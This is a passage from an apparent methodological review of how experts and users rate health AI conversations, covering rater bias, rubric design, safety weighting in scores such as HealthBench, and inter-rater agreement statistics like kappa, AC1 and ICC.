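Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared raters at three levels of experience. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, in German, 70 questions about medicines that clinicians had sent to a hospital drug information service in Hannover, Germany. Three doctors compared the chatbot's answers with those of the service's physicians. The "beginner" had one year of professional experience, the "advanced" rater had four, and the "expert", a specialist in clinical pharmacology, had 23.

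| Rater | Found an error in the chatbot's answer | Found an error in the physicians' answer | Preferred the physicians' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 45.7% | 5.7% | 98.6% |
| Advanced | 32.9% | 7.1% | 97.1% |
| Expert | 55.7% | 17.1% | 100% |

Any of the three raters could have shown which set of answers was better, but the choice of rater mattered much more for counting errors. The beginner found errors in the chatbot's answers eight times as often as in the physicians' answers, while the expert found them only about three times as often.

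The expert found the most errors, but the advanced rater found fewer in the chatbot's answers than the beginner did. The study had only one rater at each level, so it cannot separate the effect of experience from each rater's strictness. A better test would have several raters per level and include some answers with planted errors, so that the researchers could count how many each rater missed.

The raters also sometimes counted an omission as an error. Other investigators selected the most clinically relevant errors made by the physicians and the chatbot. The physicians' errors were omissions, such as not mentioning the bleeding risk of combining aspirin with another blood-thinning drug. The chatbot described tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. Separate questions about correctness and completeness would have distinguished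 omissions from false statements in the scores.

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, so its error rate is weak evidence about current agents. The effect of the choice of rater is still relevant, especially to studies where only one expert rates each conversation.

### What can distort an expert's rating

#### Hindsight

A physician who knows that decongestants were keeping the man awake will probably judge the agent more harshly for not asking about them than one who has read only the chat. Researchers can therefore have experts rate the conversation first, then reveal the outcome and ask whether the advice was right. An agent can reason well from the information it had and still be wrong. In the clinic study, for example, some final diagnoses depended on tests or specialist visits that came after the chat.

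#### Professional taste

Two physicians can disagree without either being wrong. Palepu and colleagues point out that physicians given the same patient and information may make different decisions because their circumstances differ. For example, one might want the man with the decongestant tablets to wear a blood pressure monitor for 24 hours, while another might accept a week of home readings.

Palepu and colleagues reduced the role of raters' personal taste by basing their 100 scenarios on published clinical guidelines. Each scenario ran over three visits, and specialists judged, among other things, how well the plans followed the guidelines. AMIE was at least as good as the 21 primary care physicians overall, and its plans were more precise and closer to the guidelines. A guideline gives raters a shared standard, but it also favours a system like AMIE, which searched a library of 627 guideline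 documents as it worked. No guideline settles many consumer questions, such as how to fit exercise around night shifts.

#### Long transcripts

Reading whole conversations is slow. Each coach in the Personal Health Agent test would have spent about 55 hours on the 150 scripts. Tired raters may skim and miss the faults that experts are there to find, such as the agent ignoring a symptom that the user mentioned in passing.

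Researchers can limit the length of rating sessions and randomise the order of the transcripts for each expert. They can also show each expert a few transcripts twice, once early and once late, to check whether the expert's standards have changed.

#### Recognising the agent

Experts can often tell which answers came from an AI, even without labels. In the Hannover study, the three raters identified the chatbot's answers 98.6% to 100% of the time. Length alone was a strong clue, since the chatbot's median answer had 186 words and the physicians' had 77. Raters' distrust or admiration of AI can then affect their marks.

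The clinic study hid the source more successfully. It cut AMIE's and the clinicians' lists of diagnoses to the same length and used a language model to put all the care plans into one template. The internists guessed the source correctly in 59% of cases, not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

This method works for lists and plans but not for whole conversations, because shortening and rewording a conversation changes its length and tone, which experts should also judge. Comparing two AI agents avoids the contrast between human and machine, but an expert may still recognise an agent that asks a question in every message. Researchers should at least ask experts to guess which agent they were rating, as both of these studies did, and report how often the experts guessed correctly.

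Recognition matters more if the raters have a stake in the result. In both studies, the expert raters were also authors of the paper.

### A ten-item tool for clinicians

Researchers often write their own questions for experts, which makes studies hard to compare. Yang (2026) concludes in a review that human evaluation of health care language models is not standardised enough. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) present a rubric meant to help with this. They developed it from 69 publications and three rounds of comments from 23 experts.

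OMNI has ten items: accuracy, safety, recognising uncertainty, completeness, clear communication, empathy, awareness of context, references, following instructions and avoiding coercion. Clinicians rate how strongly they agree that the answer does well on each item.

Fifteen doctors and pharmacists tried the tool on 250 pieces of content in four settings. The setting closest to consumer use had 50 health questions from Reddit, with replies from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and forum members whom Reddit's moderators had tagged as physicians. Four doctors rated the replies. More than 90% of their ratings were positive on nine of the ten items for Gemini and on seven for GPT-5. On nine items, at least 45% of their ratings of the physicians' replies were negative. The physicians were posting on a public forum, not treating patients, and Cornelisse and colleagues did not intend these replies to measure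 physicians' performance.

The pilot suggests that OMNI can distinguish between models and identify where each is weak. For example, GPT-5 did worse than Gemini on empathy and references. The doctors' written comments on the Reddit replies provided detail that the scores lacked. The most common complaints were factual errors (40 comments), irrelevant or wordy text (35) and missing references (33), and 22 comments criticised a failure to ask for clarification.

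All 15 raters said they would use OMNI again or recommend it, but they were also investigators on the study, so independent clinicians may be less enthusiastic. Raters are supposed to imagine a good expert answer before they score, and eight of the 15 felt only "somewhat confident" doing this. It would be even harder for a conversation, because a good expert might have taken it in another direction from the second message on.

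Some items also overlap. Asking for missing information counts under both recognising uncertainty and awareness of context, so an agent that fails to ask could lose marks twice. The safety item combines warning signs, urgency and harm, so a developer could not tell from a low score whether the agent had missed a symptom or had recognised it and recommended waiting too long.

OMNI's pilot covered only single outputs, each from a new chat. Researchers would need to test OMNI on whole conversations before using it to evaluate them, and they would probably have to add an item on whether the agent asked its questions early enough to affect its advice.

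## How rating rubrics are built and scored

Some rubrics, such as OMNI, ask the same questions about every answer. Others have dozens of yes/no criteria, or criteria that a physician wrote for one particular conversation. Researchers have to weigh the drawbacks of each option when they choose the answer format, how specific the questions are, whether raters score agents separately or compare them, and how much of a conversation each rating covers.

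| Option | What it is good for | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Likert item | Matters of degree, such as how clear the advice was | Raters mean different things by a 4 |
| Yes/no criterion | Checkable features, such as whether the agent asked about medicines | It takes many criteria to cover a conversation, and they miss how well the agent did something |
| General rubric | Comparing agents across many conversations | Questions are often too broad to name the fact that matters |
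| Rubric written for the case | Catching the omission that matters for this person | Expert time for every case, and results that depend on who wrote the criteria |
| Separate score for each agent | Finding out whether an agent is good enough | Raters' differing standards can hide small differences |
| Side-by-side comparison | Finding small differences between agents | One agent wins even if both are unsafe |
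| Rating per turn | Locating a false statement | Slow, and an omission belongs to no single turn |
| Rating per step, such as taking a history | Finding which part of the task went wrong | Conversations need comparable steps |
| Rating per conversation | Judging whether the exchange as a whole helped | Raters may forget an early error |

### Splitting broad questions into yes/no criteria

On a Likert item such as "The reply makes good use of the person's health data", one rater might give a reply a 4 because it mentions blood sugar, while another gives it a 2 because it leaves out cholesterol. In *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (2025), Mallinar, Faranesh and colleagues at Google tested whether yes/no criteria make ratings more consistent. The replies concerned metabolic health, which includes diabetes, cardiovascular disease and obesity.

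In an article of the same title, Metwally and McDuff (2025) describe how the method works:

1. Researchers split each Likert or open-ended question into criteria that raters can answer yes or no. The item above might become "Does the reply mention the person's cholesterol?", with a similar question for each of the other measurements.
2. This produces far too many questions for human raters. A language model therefore reads the user's query, the reply and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the criterion is relevant.
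3. Raters answer only the relevant criteria. This is the *adaptive* version of the rubric.

Three medical experts also labelled criteria as relevant or not, and the majority decided. The model's selection had an average accuracy of 77% against these labels. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed and wrongly included criteria, was 0.83. Raters agreed with each other about as well when using the model's selection as when using the experts', so the model's mistakes did little to reduce consistency.

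Agreement, measured by the ICC, was significantly higher with yes/no criteria than with Likert items, among both experts and non-experts. The adaptive rubric took less than half as long to complete as the full set of yes/no criteria, and about half as long as the Likert items. Faster and more consistent ratings are not necessarily better, because two raters can agree that a reply mentions cholesterol without knowing whether its advice about cholesterol is right.

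The researchers also tested whether the rubrics could detect missing personal data. They took the records of 141 people with metabolic conditions and had a model answer health questions about each person twice. One prompt contained all the data, while the other left out key measurements and told the model not to use personal data. An automatic judge then scored both replies. The replies without the data consistently scored lower on yes/no criteria, but the difference was smaller and inconsistent on Likert items.

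This was a fairly easy test for the yes/no rubric, because many of its criteria are about whether a reply uses the person's data. The test does not show that the rubric would catch a reply that mentions every measurement but draws the wrong conclusion. Metwally and McDuff also acknowledge that the finer gradations of a Likert scale are sometimes useful.

### RubricsTree

*RubricsTree* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to more than 100 yes/no criteria, covering medical skills as well as the use of personal data. A physician and eight health researchers and engineers developed the criteria by reviewing about 4,000 real queries to a personal health agent. They arranged them in a tree, with broad skills at the top and single criteria at the ends. For each query, a language model starts at the top and follows only the branches it classifies as relevant.

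The weights depend on the shape of the tree. The method divides the total equally among the main branches, then equally again at each fork. Suppose there are two main branches, one of them has three sub-branches, and one of those, on safety, has four criteria. Each safety criterion then has a weight of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4, or about 4%. For the final score, the method rescales the weights to cover only the selected criteria. Dividing weights equally means experts don't have to agree on them, but it also means that adding criteria to a sub-branch reduces the weight of those already there. Four more safety criteria would halve the weight of each of the original four, even though those were no less important than before.

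Six experts, one of them a physician, rated replies so the researchers could check the automated scores. The ICC between RubricsTree and the experts was 0.876 and kappa was 0.787, compared with 0.291 and 0.431 for an earlier framework with broader scores. These figures measure a language model's agreement with experts and don't show how closely two people using the criteria would agree. The physician who led the design also seems to have been on the evaluation panel, which Zhang and colleagues call "mostly disjoint" from the design group.

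Choosing the criteria is a weak point. The model selected only 69.4% of the criteria that experts chose from scratch, compared with 89.5% of those they chose by reviewing and correcting its list. The researchers take this as confirmation that the selection works, but experts given a list may accept its suggestions and overlook what is missing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may skip rare criteria that are critical for safety. If the model left out a criterion about medicines for a question about sleep, the agent in the invented conversation would lose no points for failing to ask about them.

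When the researchers replaced people's measurements with plausible wrong values, RubricsTree lowered the score in at least 97% of cases for every type of query. When data was missing, it lowered the score in 67% to 89% of cases, least often for queries about symptoms. Missing data doesn't always justify a lower score, because an agent that notices the gap and asks about it is responding correctly.

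Developers can also use the criteria to improve an agent. Zhang and colleagues had models revise their replies after feedback on the criteria they had failed, which raised scores on difficult HealthBench conversations by 18.6% to 66.4%. Developers need to evaluate an agent improved this way with a different rubric, as Zhang and colleagues did, because the agent has already received feedback on the original criteria.

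### A misleading trustworthiness score

Before testing the full Personal Health Agent, Heydari and colleagues tested its medical specialist separately. Seventeen lay readers aged 25 to 50 rated the replies that the specialist and the underlying Gemini model gave to 50 health questions. The specialist scored 96.9% for "trustworthiness" and Gemini scored 38.7%. The researchers interpreted Gemini's score as a critical failure to produce content that users see as reliable.

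The supplement shows that the question was much narrower, asking whether any statistics in the reply came from the sources it cited. Raters were to click on the links and answer yes if they found the numbers there, or no if a link was broken or the source did not contain the number. A correct statistic with a broken link would therefore count as untrustworthy. Raters had no "not applicable" option for a reply without statistics.

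Better citations could account for the whole gap. The prompts asked both systems for citations where appropriate, but the specialist had tools for searching the web and medical databases. The specialist had no advantage on the other two yes/no questions. Raters found 97.6% of its replies relevant, compared with 98.1% of Gemini's, and said that 95.6% took account of the person's details, compared with 98.6%.

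Raters may not have checked the citations. They spent 13 hours on 1,700 ratings, or about 28 seconds each, which is hardly enough time to read a reply and look up its statistics. Many probably judged by whether the reply had citations that looked credible. The raters agreed closely with one another, but they would also have agreed if they had all just looked for links.

In another test in the same paper, five physicians reviewed health summaries by the same two systems. They found the references acceptable in 77.6% of the specialist's summaries and 42.7% of Gemini's, but considered all the information accurate in 72.7% and 75.0% respectively, which is not a significant difference. When asked which summary was more "trustworthy", they picked the specialist's 82.4% of the time. The instructions this time described trustworthiness as how personalised the summary felt.

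Separate criteria would have avoided the confusion. Raters could first say whether the reply contains a statistic, then whether it cites a source, whether the link works and whether the source contains the statistic. If researchers want to know whether people trust the reply, they should ask that as well.

### General or written for the case

According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), physicians wrote 48,562 yes/no criteria for HealthBench, or about ten for each of its roughly 5,000 conversations. Criteria this specific can include the exact question an agent should have asked, but they also reflect their writers' opinions. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how different clinicians' rubrics ranked the same AI outputs. The median rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two clinicians' rubrics was between 0.38 and 0.57, depending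 on the experiment, which means the two rubrics put roughly 70% to 80% of pairs of outputs in the same order.

Experts should write the criteria before they read any agent's replies, so that fluent replies do not influence the criteria. In a multi-turn test, the criteria also have to work whichever way the conversation goes. For example, "asks about medicines before advising on sleep" is better than "asks about medicines in the second reply", which ties the question to a fixed turn.

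Each criterion should cover only one feature. HealthBench's grading instructions, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces, generally count a criterion with several parts as met only if every part is met. With a criterion like "asks about medicines and caffeine", the agent in the invented conversation would score the same as one that asked about neither.

General rubrics are easier to apply consistently if they describe what each score means. *PatientAgentBench* does this for its five-point scale of conversational quality, but tells the judge to give a 4 if the conversation is too short to assess. Very short conversations could therefore raise an agent's average. A "cannot judge" option would be better.

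### Comparing agents and rating turns

*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that choosing the better of two conversations is easier than giving each a number, because raters do not have to keep to a constant standard. Two researchers in that study agreed with a kappa of 0.83 when choosing which conversation was more likely to make a user come back. But in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, pairs of raters comparing replies had kappas between −0.02 and 0.23. They agreed better on a yes/no measure, with kappas of 0.38 to 0.51. People making comparisons can still disagree because they want different things from an agent. The two researchers in the 2020 study had shared guidance on what to look for, which may explain much of their higher agreement.

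Researchers can also compare two models during a conversation. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) describes one method in which a person chooses between the models' replies after each message they send. This shows when one model starts to do better, but neither model would have produced the resulting conversation alone.

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) compared four rating methods on 400 conversations, averaging 30 messages each, with four chatbots. Raters gave Likert scores per turn or per conversation, compared pairs of conversations, or marked whether each chatbot turn showed any of 16 behaviours, such as contradicting itself. The researchers concluded that marking behaviours was the best way to measure separate aspects of quality. However, these were open-ended chats with chatbots from 2021 or earlier. A health agent's most serious fault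 may be failing to ask a question, and raters can't assign that omission to any single turn.

The safety score also depends on how researchers combine the ratings of individual turns. It makes more sense to count a whole conversation as unsafe if one reply is dangerous than to average the turns, which would rate a conversation with one dangerous reply out of nine as 89% safe.

### Adding up the points

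In HealthBench, each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that a reply's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, divided by the total points of all the positive criteria. Negative criteria describe something undesirable, so marking one as "met" lowers the score, which can easily confuse raters.

The man with the sleep problem might have a checklist like this:

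| The agent... | Points |
|---|---|
| asks which medicines he takes, including any bought without a prescription | +10 |
| explains how to measure blood pressure at home | +6 |
| suggests what to tell his doctor | +4 |
| tells him he can ignore the pharmacy reading | −8 |

The positive points add up to 20. Suppose an agent asks about medicines, helps with the appointment and tells the man to ignore his high reading. It meets the first, third and fourth criteria and scores (10 + 4 − 8) / 20 = 30%. An agent that only explains how to measure blood pressure also scores 6 / 20 = 30%, even though it doesn't tell him to ignore the reading.

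The agent in the original conversation explained the home readings and wrote the list for the doctor, so it scores 50%. An agent that did everything in the rubric, including the harmful item, would score higher, at 60%. A larger penalty would help, but less in a long rubric. With 60 positive points available, even the maximum penalty of 10 lowers the score by only 17 percentage points.

Rounding negative scores up to zero can also hide harm. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) follows HealthBench's official method, which includes negative conversation scores in the average and raises the average to zero only if it is negative. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* instead describes raising each negative reply score to zero before averaging. If nine conversations score 80% and one scores −40%, the official method gives an average of 68% and the other gives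 72%.

### Keeping dangerous errors out of the average

No choice of weights can fully prevent an agent that fails on safety from outscoring a safer one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves this for weighted averages in general. Suppose safety has weight *w*, and agent A gets full marks for everything else but zero for safety, so its score is 1 − *w*. Agent B gets the same mark, *b*, for everything, including safety, so its score is *b*. Agent A scores higher whenever *b* is less than 1 − *w*.

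*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) uses a rubric that gives medical safety a weight of 0.167 when scoring agents that explain health check-ups. An agent that scored zero on safety could therefore get 83% overall and beat one that scored 80% on every measure. The researchers record critical failures separately for this reason. However, their safety score covers only harmful statements, not omissions, so failing to ask about the decongestant would not affect it.

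Another solution is to override the score. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI clinicians, gives a reply zero if it contains any critical error. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives no points for an item with a safety-critical error, and reports a separate safety score. But an agent with some of these zeros can still have a high average. An agent that is perfect in 95 conversations and dangerous in five would average 95%, ahead of a safe agent that averages 90%.

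The threshold should therefore apply to the agent as a whole. For example, researchers could decide in advance that no more than 1% of conversations may contain a critical error, and compare average scores only among agents that meet this limit. They would need about 300 conversations without a critical error to be reasonably confident that an agent's true rate is below 1%.

Researchers also have to define what counts as a critical error before they see the results. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has them list the essential safety requirements for each case before viewing any responses, and separate them from cautions that are useful but not essential. Raters then flag safety-critical errors separately from the numerical score.

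The rubric should list dangerous omissions, which are common. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all failed 55 of the 108 most important criteria. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, report that the models in this comparison met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the critical ones. The test had only five scenarios, which clinicians had deliberately made difficult, so these rates are not typical of everyday questions. But they do show that an unweighted checklist can hide failures on critical criteria. Jiang and colleagues also recommend scoring completeness and correctness separately.

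### Paired questions for users and experts

A study with both kinds of rater needs two versions of the rubric. For each topic, the user gets a question about their own experience or plans, and the expert gets one about the content. A set for the invented conversation could look like this:

| Topic | Question for the man | Question for a physician |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Did the agent ask enough about your situation? (1–5) | Did the agent ask which medicines he takes, including any bought without a prescription? (yes/no) |
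| Home readings | How and when will you measure your blood pressure? (in his own words) | Were the instructions for measuring it correct? (yes/no) |
| Urgency | How soon do you think you need to see someone about the reading? (in his own words) | Was it appropriate to let him wait three weeks for his appointment? (too long / about right / sooner than needed / cannot judge) |
| Practicality | Could you follow this advice in a normal week? (1–5) | Did the agent ask whether anything would make it hard to follow? (yes/no) |
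| Appointment | Does the list include everything you want to ask? (yes/no) | Does the list leave out anything his doctor would need? (yes/no, and what) |
| Next step | How confident are you that you know what to do next? (1–5) | If he does what the agent advised, how serious is the worst likely harm? (none / mild / moderate / severe) |

The study should also give both groups a few identically worded items, such as "The agent asked enough questions before giving advice", so that researchers can compare their ratings directly.

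The order of the questions also matters. If researchers ask the man about cold remedies, they should ask that last, because the question could reveal the agent's mistake and change his other ratings.

### Piloting and training

In a pilot, a few raters of each kind test the rubric on a small set of conversations, ideally including some with planted faults. The researchers look for questions that raters answer differently, ask the raters why, and change the wording. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants found a five-point scale for style confusing. The researchers cut the scale to three levels and changed another question, about whether a reply was reasonable, to yes or no.

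Physicians often disagree about advice that an agent only implies. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares two groups of physicians on 82,500 met-or-not-met decisions. The harder cases often involved plausible replies that did not spell out when to seek emergency care, which medicines to avoid or how to follow up. A criterion such as "says when high blood pressure needs urgent care" should therefore specify whether the phrase "if it gets much higher" is enough.

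Researchers should test the new wording on conversations they did not use to revise it. Otherwise, they may only have fixed the disagreements they already knew about. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) does this for a checklist for assessing research papers. The researchers measured agreement on each question for papers about post-traumatic stress disorder, revised the checklist, and then tested it in other fields as well.

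Raters need practice before they start. Finch and colleagues had raters practice on three invented conversations for each task. After each one, raters saw where their answers differed from the researchers' and why. Only those who made very few mistakes on the third conversation could go on to rate real ones. This makes ratings more consistent, but if the researchers' answers are wrong, raters will learn the same mistakes. For medical criteria, several clinicians should agree on the practice answers first.

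Direct users should not have this kind of training, because nobody else can tell them whether they felt heard. They may still need an explanation of how the scale works.

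## How far raters agree, and how many are needed

Even trained raters disagree about some conversations. Researchers need to measure how often, because a score that depends on who gave it is a poor basis for choosing an agent. They can do this for experts and lay readers but not for direct users, since each conversation has only one direct user.

### The main measures of agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It can be high by chance alone. Two raters who each mark a random 90% of conversations as "met" will agree on 82% of them.

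Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1 all correct for this with the same formula, in which *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance:

(*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. These statistics differ only in how they estimate chance agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha instead compares the average disagreement between ratings of the same case, *D*ₒ, with the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole study, *D*ₑ. For scores, researchers usually square the differences, so a 1 and a 5 count as a much larger disagreement than a 4 and a 5. The ICC, which the coaching study used, counts differences in raters' strictness as noise unless researchers choose a version that ignores them.

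*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) matches these statistics to types of data, and the table mostly follows its advice. In the formulas, *a* and *b* are the shares of cases that the first and second rater mark as "met", and *q* is the share of all ratings that are "met".

| Statistic | Formula for a yes/no criterion | Data it suits |
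|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | *p*ₒ = matching pairs of ratings / all pairs of ratings of the same case | Any categories, as a first look |
| Cohen's kappa | *p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | Two raters, a fixed set of categories |
| Fleiss' kappa | *p*ₑ = *q*² + (1 − *q*)² | Two or more raters, unordered categories, the same number of ratings for every case |
| Gwet's AC1 | *p*ₑ = 2*q*(1 − *q*) | Two or more raters, unordered categories, especially if one answer is much more common |
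| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ | Any number of raters, any scale, missing ratings |
| ICC | variance between conversations / total variance | Scores on a scale, preferably from three or more raters |

For ordered scales, a weighted kappa or Gwet's AC2 gives partial credit when raters choose nearby scores. Ordinary kappa gives no partial credit, and *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) points out that it treats even two closely related diagnoses as a complete disagreement. Ordinary kappa therefore suits a checklist better than a list of possible diagnoses.

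Kappa and alpha are often close to each other and well below raw agreement. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers were correct. Their raw agreement averaged 84.1%, their kappa 0.612 and their alpha 0.598.

### One set of labels, two very different results

The physicians who labelled HealthBench replies marked 77% of criteria as met and agreed in 77.5% of cases. Nearly all cases (94.1%) had exactly two physicians, so the following example treats them all that way. In 400 typical cases, the labels would look like this:

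| | Physician B: met | Physician B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Physician A: met | 263 | 45 |
| Physician A: not met | 45 | 47 |

For kappa, chance agreement is 0.77² + 0.23², or about 0.646. Kappa is therefore (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.354. AC1 is therefore (0.775 − 0.354) / (1 − 0.354), or about 0.65.

The gap comes entirely from how the two statistics estimate chance agreement. Kappa's estimate is about 65%, the rate at which two physicians would agree if each marked 77% of criteria as met at random, so 77.5% is not much higher. AC1 is based on the assumption that raters guess only when they are unsure, and that a lopsided set of answers is a sign they were mostly sure. As one answer becomes more common, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0. The two statistics are equal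 when the answers split evenly. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that kappa can become misleading once one answer accounts for more than about 60% of cases, and the share in HealthBench is well above that.

The table of counts is more informative than kappa or AC1. When one physician marks a criterion as met, the other agrees 85% of the time (263 of 308), but when one marks it as not met, the other agrees only 51% of the time (47 of 92). The physicians agree least on failures, which an evaluation exists largely to find. Kappa reflects this disagreement much more than AC1 does.

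AC1 can also be misleadingly high in small samples. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) describes two clinicians who assessed ten patients for dependent personality disorder. One clinician diagnosed it in one patient and the other in none, so they agreed on nine patients, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89. The researchers, who include Gwet, consider AC1 the better measure. But the clinicians never agreed that anyone had the disorder, so the sample provides no evidence that both could recognise it.

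Verbal labels add to the confusion. A widely used scale calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", so the HealthBench labels would be fair by kappa and substantial by AC1. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that the scale's creators acknowledged its boundaries were arbitrary, and Geijer and colleagues consider the scale inappropriate for AC1. A study should report raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together, with the counts used to calculate them.

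#### Agreement depends on the question

In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians labelled AI replies to simulated users in a suicidal or self-harm crisis. The table shows how far the clinicians agreed on five kinds of criteria.

| Criteria on whether the reply... | Share met | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| includes a safety disclaimer | 5% | 92.8% | 0.27 | 0.92 |
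| avoids moralising | 90% | 85.9% | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| recognises the crisis | 75% | 75.1% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| calms the situation | 45% | 80.9% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| points to practical help | 64% | 89.5% | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Raw agreement and AC1 both suggest that raters agree less on recognising the crisis than on moralising. Kappa suggests the reverse, so a researcher who used only kappa would rewrite the criteria on moralising instead.

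Kappa was 0.64 when all criteria were pooled, but the separate kappas for each criterion averaged only 0.43. The pooled figure is higher partly because it gives raters credit for knowing that disclaimers and moralising are uncommon. The same applies to the HealthBench example, which combines 34 criteria, so agreement within a typical criterion is probably lower than 0.36.

Rein and colleagues also asked the clinicians to rate the safety of 492 individual turns. Kappa was about 0.03, and the researchers discarded these ratings. If nearly all the turns were safe, that would partly explain the low kappa, because kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree if one answer is much more common than the others. The result is still a reason not to assume that raters can judge individual turns as consistently as they judge a final reply.

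Raters can agree very closely when the question is concrete. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency conversations and judged whether the AI had given in to the patient. Their kappa was 0.94.

### Where HealthBench physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement in all 60,896 HealthBench judgements, which 186 physicians had made on 29,511 cases. A case is one reply judged on one criterion. The researchers used a statistical model to divide the variation in the labels into three shares:

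- 2.4% came from the physician, because some are stricter than others.
- 15.8% came from the criterion, because some are harder to meet.
- 81.8% was left over.

Because the physician share is small, replacing a few unusually strict or lenient raters would do little to reduce disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

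Which criterion is being rated helps predict whether a reply passes, but it explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Among groups of criteria, disagreement was highest for seeking context (30.0%) and lowest for expressing uncertainty (19.2%). Criteria with more value judgements in their wording produced more disagreement, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of it. Physicians disagreed no less when the topic seemed to match their specialty, though this test was weak because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had rated.

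A model that used features such as reply length could barely predict which cases physicians would disagree on. It scored 0.58, where guessing would score 0.5.

#### Missing information

The most useful finding concerns 8,526 cases for which physicians had separately classified the kind of uncertainty in the user's conversation.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
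| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement (disagreements divided by agreements) by 2.55, which roughly doubled the disagreement rate. Insufficient context alone, which was labelled separately, multiplied the odds by 1.56. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

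Test case writers should therefore fill in any details they left out by accident. If a case omits the user's age, one physician may picture a healthy 30-year-old and another a frail 80-year-old, and they will judge the same advice differently. Deliberate gaps should stay because they test whether the agent asks, but the rubric must specify exactly which question earns credit.

This advice may help less than the odds ratio suggests. The three groups of conversations could differ in other ways, such as which criteria applied to them, and the classification explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. A direct test would be to add the missing facts to the same conversations and have physicians rate them again.

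#### What the leftover share cannot tell us

The leftover 81.8% of the variation includes real differences between replies as well as disagreement between physicians. The model had no separate term for the case, so if both physicians agreed that one reply met a criterion and another did not, that difference went into the leftover share.

The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the 81.8% is disagreement about the same case. With two raters and yes/no labels, the variance within cases is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so roughly 62% of the variation is disagreement about the same case. General strictness accounts for 2.4 percentage points of that, which leaves about 60 of the 81.8 points as other disagreement. The remaining 22 or so points are differences between replies that the physicians agreed on.

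No physician rated the same HealthBench case twice, so the data also cannot separate stable opinions from passing ones within the leftover share. A physician who found a reply too cautious may always think so, or may have been tired that afternoon. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of an ambiguous breast biopsy only 53% of the time. They suggest that such inconsistency might account for 20% to 40% of the leftover share, but this is a guess based on a very different task.

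### How many raters per conversation

The ICC is the usual starting point for deciding how many raters to use, but it comes in several versions. Geijer and colleagues recommend settling four questions before calculating it:

- Do the same raters score every conversation?
- Do these raters stand for a larger population, or are they the only ones of interest?
- Will the study use one rater's score or the average of several?
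- Does it matter if one rater is always a point lower than another? If so, the study needs the *agreement* version of the ICC. If only the order of the conversations matters, it needs the *consistency* version.

If ρ is the ICC for a single rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

*k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

With a single-rater ICC of 0.43, the average of three raters has a reliability of 3 × 0.43 / (1 + 2 × 0.43), or 0.69. The average of five has a reliability of 0.79, and each extra rater improves reliability by less than the one before.

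| Single-rater ICC | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 17 |
| 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 9 |
| 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 4 |
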